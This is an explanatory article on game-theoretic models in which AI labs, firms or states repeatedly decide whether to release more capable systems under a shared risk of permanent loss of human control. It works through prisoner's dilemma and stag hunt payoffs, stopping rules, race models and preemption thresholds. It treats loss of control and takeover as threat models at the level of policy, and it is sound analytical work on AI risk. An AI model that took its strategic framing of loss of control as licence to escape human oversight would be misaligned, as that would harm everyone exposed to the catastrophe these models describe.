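# Game-theoretic models of repeated AI release decisions under a risk of losing control

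## The decision being modelled and the terms needed to follow it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it for more than a decade to study competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In one family of these models, the players are companies or states that repeatedly decide whether to release a more capable system when doing so might cause a permanent loss of human control. A release brings its maker profit or power, but it also carries some chance of a loss of control from which nobody recovers, including rivals who held back.

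Heads of leading AI companies describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two firms that both say they want to coordinate should find it hard.

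"Release" here means putting a more capable system into use, and "hold" means not doing so in the current round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already frame part of their safety policy this way, and each has set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deploy-or-withhold question. Real decisions are rarely so clear-cut, because a lab can keep a system from its customers and still use it in-house, above all to help build the next one. A hold is therefore weaker than a "pause", in which development itself stops for a time. In-house use matters more as AI does more of the work of AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) treats the start of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones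 still) as a button that a developer either presses or does not press, but concedes that the button is mostly a convenient abstraction.

People also use "loss of control" to mean very different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus, even on whether humans could later regain control. They propose three degrees: deviations that are easy to contain, "bounded" losses that do great damage but can be contained, though not easily, and "strict" losses that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The models mostly assume something like a strict loss, after which no player receives any further payoff. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes bounded accidents that frighten everyone and change what they do next.

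### The parts of a model

Such a model has to specify seven things: the players, the state of the world, the actions open to each player, the hazard, the payoffs, each player's information, and the solution concept, which is the rule for predicting the players' behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) specify all seven compactly in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a sequel to their July paper, so their model is a good example.

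Their players are two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The state is everything about the present that affects future payoffs. Here it consists of each firm's capability and a safety threshold, which is the highest level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle without risk. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero to one. Zero is a pause, and one is racing, which means advancing at maximum speed whatever the risk. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed between zero and one, so a firm that races will eventually overtake it. A firm that is pacing advances only as fast as the threshold does.

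The hazard is the probability of loss of control per round or, where time runs continuously as it does here, its rate per unit of time. In the September model, the hazard is zero while the frontier stays at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold it may jump to some positive level, and it never falls as the gap between frontier and threshold widens. A pause in this model does not remove the danger immediately, because a system that is too capable for current safety knowledge keeps generating risk until that knowledge catches up. In the July paper, the hazard comes only from pushing the technology further, so it vanishes as soon as the leading firm stops. The same two economists made these assumptions within two months of each other, and the assumptions lead to quite different conclusions about what a pause achieves. Both papers model the development of systems, not their release.

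In the September model, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. The firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, equal progress by both leaves both better off. The firm's payoff is the sum of its profits over time, with later profits counting for less and each weighted by the chance that disaster has not yet struck.

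When the players are states, the payoff looks more like a prize. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state either implements the technology or waits until it understands it better, and the game's state variable is how much each side knows. Unlike the firms' payoffs, the states' payoffs include enmity, which is how bad a player considers a rival's victory compared with a shared disaster.

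Models differ a good deal in what the players know. In the basic version of both Fudenberg and Koh papers, firms see each other's progress at once. The July paper then adds a detection lag (the time between a rival's action and the moment it can be seen), and the September paper hides a firm's internal capability until the firm deploys. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) focuses on information, comparing races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or public.

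### Two labs and a shared risk

To illustrate the solution concepts, suppose two labs, A and B, choose at the same time in every round whether to release or hold. If both make the same choice, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one releases, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A releases | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

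If at least one lab releases in a round, both labs collect that round's payoffs, and then loss of control occurs with probability p. After that, both get 0 in every round. The probability is the same whether one lab releases or both do. The labs have a discount factor of 0.9, which means they value a payoff next round at 0.9 times the same payoff this round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

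Suppose the labs ignore later rounds. If B holds, A gets 1.5 by releasing and 1 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0.5 by holding. Release strictly dominates hold, meaning that A does better by releasing whatever B does, here by 0.5. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The only one in the single round is for both labs to release.

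The game in the table above is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines that game by four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, so that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. In the table, R and P are both 1, because two labs that both release cancel out each other's advantage and the payoffs don't yet include the danger.

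Including the risk of losing control changes the payoffs. We assume for now that both labs will hold in every later round, whatever happens in this one. Surviving this round is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to each lab. Each keeps the full 9 if neither releases, and 9 × (1 − p) on average if at least one does. A's totals are as follows.

| | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A releases alone (T) | 10.32 | 9.60 |
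| Both hold (R) | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Both release (P) | 9.82 | 9.10 |
| A holds alone (S) | 9.32 | 8.60 |

At a hazard of 2%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gains 0.32 by defecting, but each loses 0.18 if both defect.

At a hazard of 10%, R now exceeds T, so a lab whose rival holds would rather hold too. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which R exceeds both T and P, and both of these exceed S. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau where two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise. In the example, both labs hold in one and both release in the other. Both labs prefer the first, but a lab that expects its rival to release should release as well, because the hazard is present either way and holding alone would only lower its payoff by 0.5. The earlier game becomes a stag hunt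 when 9p exceeds 0.5, which happens at a hazard of about 5.6%.

A stag hunt is the better of the two situations, though perhaps by less than one would hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, players who have no idea what the other will do, and so treat both choices as equally likely, should take the safe hare whenever T + P is larger than R + S. At a hazard of 10% the sums are 18.7 and 18.6, so a lab that gave even odds on its rival would still release. It would hold only above a hazard of about 11%. Between 5.6% and 11%, holding is an equilibrium, but a lab will hold only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Conitzer finds the same two game forms in the decision to start recursive self-improvement. Which one applies depends on how large the risk is and whether two developers' risks add up.

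### What repetition changes

If the hazard is 2% per round of release, the chance of keeping control through twenty rounds is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of losing it by then is about 33%. Adding up twenty lots of 2% would give 40%, which is too high because each later 2% applies only if the labs have kept control until then. The probability of loss passes one half in the thirty-fifth round and keeps rising towards certainty. In continuous-time models with a constant hazard rate h, the chance of keeping control until time t is e^(−ht).

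Experiments with people and language models use games with the same gap between immediate gain and later loss. In the AI race studied in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that chooses the unsafe option moves 1.5 steps along a track in a round, while a company that chooses the safe option pays for it and moves one step. Within a single round, unsafe strictly dominates safe, just as release dominates hold. At the end of the race, the winner faces a risk of a setback that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. Only the winner bears this risk, whereas in the two-lab example a careful lab suffers the same loss as a careless one.

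This shared ending separates these models from ordinary repeated games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a discount factor works mathematically like a probability that the game continues for another round; game theorists call it the shadow of the future. Usually that probability is fixed from outside, but here the players change it themselves. When any lab releases at a hazard of 2%, the effective weight on the next round drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. If both labs release in every round, each can expect a total of 1 / (1 − 0.882), about 8.5, instead of 10. Perpetual release therefore lowers each lab's expected total by about 15%, which is less than the 33% chance of ruin within twenty rounds might suggest. The loss is this small because the labs are impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff twenty rounds away carries a weight of only 0.12.

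Repetition also lets the labs react to each other, which a one-off model cannot capture. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of AI competition, has several teams race to build the first AI and choose how much to skimp on safety. Each team decides once, and Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept needed. When the decision is repeated, a lab can base its choice on what its rival did before. It can promise to hold as long as the rival holds, and threaten to release if the rival releases.

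A threat only works if the player who makes it would carry it out. Suppose the hazard is 10%, both labs are holding, and A announces that it will answer any release by B with one release of its own, after which both will go back to holding. If B releases and the world survives, A gets 9.6 from carrying out the threat and 10 from ignoring it, so the threat is empty. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires strategies that remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if both labs followed those strategies. A threat that both labs will release in every round from then on meets this requirement, because a lab that held alone against a rival that always releases would face the same hazard and earn half as much.

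Such threats can support restraint only if there is no known last round. In a known final round, release dominates, so both labs release. In the round before, neither lab can earn later restraint by holding back, and at a hazard of 2% the extra 0.5 from releasing outweighs the danger to a future worth less than 8. So they release then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that people playing long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

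Open-ended games, by contrast, tend to have a great many subgame-perfect equilibria. One common way to narrow them down is to consider only strategies that ignore any part of the past that no longer affects payoffs. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives the general definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state. In the two-lab example, the only part of the past that still affects payoffs is whether control has been lost, so a lab with a Markov strategy does the same thing in every round, without rewarding or punishing the other lab for its past choices. Both labs releasing forever is a Markov perfect equilibrium at any hazard.

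The example keeps so little record of past play because it leaves out growing capability. Its payoffs and hazard are the same in every round, and two labs that release together end up no richer than two that hold. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, joint progress raises both firms' profits. Leaving out this growth makes restraint look better, because nothing is lost if nobody ever releases. It also removes the most obvious lasting effect of a past release. When capability is part of the state, a firm that raced in an earlier round is ahead in the current one, and its rival can respond to that lead without basing its strategy on past behaviour.

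## When a single developer without rivals would stop

To judge how much danger competition adds, it helps to know how much risk a developer would take without competitors. Suppose one owner controls both labs in the two-lab example. The labs' payoffs add up to 2 in every cell of the table, so a release only moves money from one lab to the other while exposing both to a loss of control. The owner would never release at any hazard above zero, so rivalry alone drives every release in that example. But real systems also create new wealth, and once a release makes its developer permanently richer, even a developer without rivals has a reason to take some risk.

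### The stopping rule

Suppose a release carries a one-off probability p of losing control and, if all goes well, raises every future payoff by a proportion g. Let V be the value of those payoffs if the developer holds for good. Releasing once and then holding is worth (1 − p)(1 + g)V, which is more than V when

p < 1 − 1/(1 + g).

A permanent gain of 10% therefore justifies any risk below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. For small gains the cutoff is close to g itself, so as a rough guide the developer keeps releasing while the proportional gain exceeds the risk. (This assumes that the danger strikes before any payoff arrives. If the developer first collects one round's payoff, as in the two-lab example, the cutoff is about 10.1%.)

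Now let the gains shrink and the risks grow from one release to the next.

| Release | Gain | Risk | Highest acceptable risk | Expected value if the developer stops here (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2% | 16.7% | 1.176 |
| Second | 10% | 3% | 9.1% | 1.255 |
| Third | 5% | 4% | 4.8% | 1.265 |
| Fourth | 2% | 5% | 2.0% | 1.226 |

The developer stops before the fourth release, after running a total risk of 8.7%. The third release is barely worthwhile, adding 0.8% to the developer's expected value at a 4% risk of ending everything.

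Looking one release ahead is enough here only because each release offers a worse balance of gain and risk than the one before. If a fifth release offered a 10% gain at a 1% risk, the developer would accept the fourth to reach it, because the two together would multiply the expected value by 1.055.

Fudenberg and Koh use the continuous version of this rule in *Racing to Ruin*. A lone firm keeps developing until the proportional growth in profit from further progress falls to the hazard rate. Suppose a firm starts with 10 units of capability, adds one a year, earns profit in proportion to its capability and faces a hazard of 5% a year. At capability A, another unit raises profit by a proportion 1/A, so the firm stops after ten years at 20 units, where that proportion equals 5%. By then its profit has doubled, and it has run a 39% chance of disaster. Two competing firms in the model never stop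 earlier than a lone firm would.

### Patience, wealth and other people

The rule does not depend on the discount factor, because a permanent gain and a permanent loss both apply to the whole future. The discount factor does matter when the gain is temporary. In the two-lab example, releasing alone added 0.5 to one round's payoff and nothing afterwards, which justified a risk of up to 5.6% with a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future at stake would be worth 99 instead of 9, and the cutoff would fall to 0.5%.

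The rule also counts a doubling of profit as twice as good. That may suit a firm, but for people each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much this matters. In the simpler of two models, a society can run an advanced AI that raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk δ of killing everyone. It should stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

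Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The ratio v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If well-being rose in proportion to consumption, v would be 1 and the society would stop where the lone firm stops, when growth equals the hazard. For the United States, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Growth must then be at least six times the hazard for the AI to be worth running. At 10% growth, the hazard can be at most about 1.7% a year.

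Below that limit, how long a society would run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a hazard of 1% a year, a society with these preferences would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it would stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. At a hazard of 2%, it would not start at either value of γ. Jones calls both hazard figures made up, and the results differ so much between them that no single answer deserves much weight.

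In Jones's second model, the risk arises only once, when the AI is adopted. The cutoff is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is expected welfare without the AI and U₁ is expected welfare with it if nothing goes wrong. This is the same stopping rule, with welfare in place of profit. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and one that brings a "singularity", meaning immediate infinite consumption.

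| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 2, a value of life of 6 implies that the average American has six sevenths of the maximum well-being, and ordinary growth would supply half of the remaining gain anyway. Anyone who thinks life could become much better than this ceiling allows will accept a higher risk than Jones calculates. The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives, because that gain and the danger are both measured in years of life.

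Discounting the future less can lower or raise the cutoff. In Jones's model with γ = 2, it lowers the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake. If the AI also halves the death rate, it raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. Mortality is part of the discount rate in the model, so halving it cuts the combined rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. I would treat the 91.2% figure more as a warning about near-zero discount rates than as a guide to policy.

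Jones's decision-maker is a planner who counts everyone, while the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers lose only their profits in a disaster. Suppose a loss of control does nine times as much harm to other people as to the developer. A developer who counted that harm would accept a risk of at most about 1% for a 10% gain, instead of 9.1%. If the release also made everyone else 10% better off, and the developer counted that too, the cutoff would return to 9.1%. Concern for others therefore calls for more caution only to the extent that they share more of the danger than of the benefits. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones also notes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

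### When holding still is also dangerous

The models so far assume that a developer who stops is safe. That is true if the only risk is transition risk, which comes from the act of advancing, as in a laboratory experiment that might go wrong. A developer who stops can still face state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous position and lasts as long as the position does, as with a stock of nuclear weapons.

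Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study technology as a whole and begin with state risk alone. The hazard δ(A) depends on the level of technology A, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all time. Since technology passes through each level once, X can also be added up level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

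Faster progress lowers total risk because it shortens the time spent at each level. A civilisation that takes 20 years to cross a stretch of technology with a hazard of 1% a year faces an 18% risk of disaster. At double the speed, the risk is 9.5%. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model because any constant hazard eventually brings disaster.

Speed helps in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. In their second model, society consumes a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and β is greater than both α and 1. For a given x, better technology raises the hazard. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and miss the forgone consumption less, so they choose a lower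 x. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough, the hazard first rises and then falls, and survival becomes possible.

Transition risk weakens the case for speed. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running them avoids it. In the version released a year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, they add that this rate can be finite if running experiments closer together makes them more dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

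2PM takes this as an argument against pausing AI: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." I don't think that follows. The result in the state-risk model applies when all technology speeds up or slows down together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample for when it does not. In it, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk X is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. People who want to pause AI while safety research continues have something like this second case in mind.

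Fudenberg and Koh make the same separation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Suppose it rises half as fast as a racing firm advances, and the hazard above it is a constant 5% a year. A firm that starts at the threshold, races for one year and then pauses will be half a year's progress above the threshold, which will take another year to catch up. The firm therefore faces two years of hazard, for a total risk of 9.5%. If the risk came only from advancing, it would end when the firm paused, and the total would be 4.9%.

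Under pure transition risk, a temporary pause only delays the next risk unless that risk falls in the meantime. For a firm above the safety threshold, a pause must last longer the further above the threshold the firm is when the pause begins. If the hazard is a constant λ, the firm starts a distance D above the threshold, and safety work closes that gap at speed s, the chance of getting through the pause is e^(−λD/s). Stopping earlier, when D is smaller, therefore improves that chance.

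### How long to wait

If waiting makes a release safer but leaves other dangers in place, the developer needs a release date as well as a cutoff. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that humanity faces a background extinction risk of h per year, which a successful superintelligent system would end, and that the risk of deploying that system falls at a rate a per year. Waiting is better as long as the chance of a successful deployment grows at a proportional rate above h, so it is best to deploy when the remaining risk has fallen to h/(a + h). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety improving by 10% a year, that is about 1%.

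A government that cares mainly about its own survival may face a much higher background risk, for example from nuclear war. If that risk is 1% a year, the government would deploy once the risk of losing control fell to about 9%. Binder adds that publishing a safety technique could backfire by bringing the risk of losing control below a government's cutoff while it is still above humanity's. But in the model this risk keeps falling even without the technique, so the government would soon have deployed at 9% anyway. The concern therefore applies only if safety progress would otherwise have stalled.

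*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) replaces the background risk of extinction with ordinary death. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk p below 97%. This is the stopping rule with a 35-fold gain, and the result depends almost entirely on the size of that gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

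Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now, so Bostrom then makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before. He also adds discounting and lets safety improve with time. With these changes, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little.

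Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. This advice depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that the risk of AI catastrophe comes from launching the system, so a finished system that nobody has launched adds none. Under the state risk in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, building the system quickly would be much less attractive. When Bostrom makes waiting more dangerous by doubling the ordinary death rate, the best pauses become only moderately shorter.

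The larger reservation is that Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. For someone who gives those generations full weight, a lower risk of extinction may far outweigh the years of life that existing people would lose to a delay.

In *The Oracle's Gambit* by Landolt and colleagues, a lab can release a model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to cyber defenders a chosen number of weeks before attackers. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week that attackers go without the model. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks. In units where one week of attacks on a fully exposed flaw causes a loss of 1, defenders gain 3.48 compared with immediate public release, and the lab's penalty for the delay is 1.2. The 24-week result depends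 on the weekly penalty of 0.05, which Landolt and colleagues chose from within the range where a head start of intermediate length is best. A higher penalty would shorten the head start.

The risk in their model is misuse, and a staged release works because the system reaches the people who repair software before those who attack it. When the system itself might escape control, giving it to trustworthy users first helps only if they discover the fault while someone can still correct it.

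## The view that rivalry makes reckless release rational

A developer without rivals stops when the benefit of the next step no longer justifies its risk. If a rival is about to take that step anyway, stopping achieves much less, because the world still faces most of the danger and the cautious developer gives up the prize. Each developer can then have good reason to take a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid.

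*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on models of patent races, a milder version of this problem that economists have studied since the late 1970s. The losers of a patent race lose only what they spent on it, while a race for powerful AI could end in a disaster that hurts the losers as much as the winner.

### A race to build the first system

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first published *Racing to the precipice* as a technical report in 2013, and several later models build on it. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.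 Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In this model, teams release an AI when they build it, so "building" here corresponds to "releasing" in other models.

If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose A leads B by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, B must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If B lets A win, it gets (1 − e)s. So B overtakes when

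s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

A would therefore risk losing if it were safer than Δ/e, and it has no reason to be less safe because it already wins at that level. In equilibrium, A chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70% if enmity is 1 and 40% if enmity is 0.5.

If the teams are exactly equal, both take no precautions and disaster is certain. Each gets a payoff of 0, but neither can do better alone, because if one team became more careful, the other would win and its system would still cause the disaster.

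The teams take more care when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and it values winning es more than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when es/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this is above 1.

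In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas for all three cases give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

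Raising the number of teams from two to five increases the risk in every column, as does raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. But more teams can also lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk when teams know only their own capability falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

A higher µ always lowers the risk, because differences in capability then matter more than what a team can gain by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes any precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They see more scope for reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects,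 and for reducing the number of teams through mergers.

The model's most surprising result is that information generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position might already be ahead, so extra risk could spoil a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of such a win, so it has less reason to be careful. When all capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut their precautions if they are nearly level. However, public information is safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both numbers at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone knows all capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own.

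This result is fragile because it assumes that the slightest lead decides the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a small lead makes a team only somewhat more likely to win. Publishing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut more corners if they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are nearly decisive. Real AI projects involve a lot of luck, so *Racing to the precipice* is weak grounds for keeping capabilities secret.

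The model is also a one-shot game, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, it can't address how teams might watch a rival and coordinate with it over time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe teams gradually lowering their safety in response to each other, but only as an informal account of how they might reach the equilibrium. The teams also can't decline to build, so the model shows how much a race can reduce safety once every team has committed to racing, but not whether they would commit.

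### Why more firms may mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to arrive first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same fixed pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

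The no-information case in *Racing to the precipice* suggests why rivalry might make reckless release rational. A firm's own precautions protect it only if it wins the race. Its chance of winning falls from a half with two equal firms to a tenth with ten, while the incentive to get ahead remains.

Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

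In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 300 in a disaster. The risk of disaster is 10% with two firms and rises by five percentage points with each further firm. With five firms, building AGI is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0. With six, it is worth 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 300 = −20. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race still faces a 30% risk of losing 300, which is worth −90, so it would be much better off winning at −20.

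Whether a firm should stay in the race at all is a separate question. One of six equal firms can expect 70/6 − 90, or about −78, if it stays. If it leaves, it can expect −90 if the risk remains 30%, but −75 if its departure lowers the risk to the five-firm level of 25%, in which case it would do better to leave. Dziuda's explanation therefore works best when one firm's exit barely changes the risk, which is more plausible for a small developer than for one of two leaders.

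In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can put them into safety as well as speed, so a tax on computing power could do harm. In a crowded market, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

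Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances, as can mechanisms that let a firm commit itself to safety. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This result is more hopeful than the rest of the model might suggest, since it gives a single firm some influence over the whole race. But the commitment has to be believable, and a firm that only promises to be careful has a strong incentive to break its promise.

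The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in developing it. They may want a rule that slows everyone down because they would lose their lead if they slowed down alone. Racing is therefore poor evidence that an executive's warnings are insincere, though this doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

### How the cost of a catastrophe cancels out

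Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible danger would not make rivals stop, because the danger can become irrelevant to their decision. Tan treats release ("deployment" in the paper) as a real option, meaning an irreversible investment that its owner may make at any time. The owner usually gains by waiting while the outcome is uncertain, but a rival who might move first takes away much of that gain.

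Two states compete to release AGI, and the first release ends the game. The state that releases is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI and π the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The leader pays a cost I to release. The follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs each state D. The two expected payoffs are

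Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Leading is therefore better than following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold and which does not depend on D. The leader expects to gain from the release only if V exceeds the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a state releases at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

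In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with a release cost of 10 and an 80% chance that the system is safe, the thresholds for V are as follows.

| | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leader breaks even | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Both states together break even | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If AGI is worth 25 and a catastrophe does 100 in damage, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. If the damage is 200, they expect to lose 30 and 40. The leader is better off by 10 in both cases, so a worse catastrophe doesn't delay the release. It does widen the range of values at which the leader releases at a loss. Tan's proof gives a minimum size of catastrophe for this range to exist, but that condition doesn't follow from the two thresholds. When the winner takes everything, the range exists for a catastrophe of any size,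 as long as safety is uncertain.

The last row of the table shows the threshold for a planner who cares about both states. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, because both states suffer it. So even a state that never released when it expected to lose by doing so would release earlier than is best for the two states together.

#### What the cancellation leaves out

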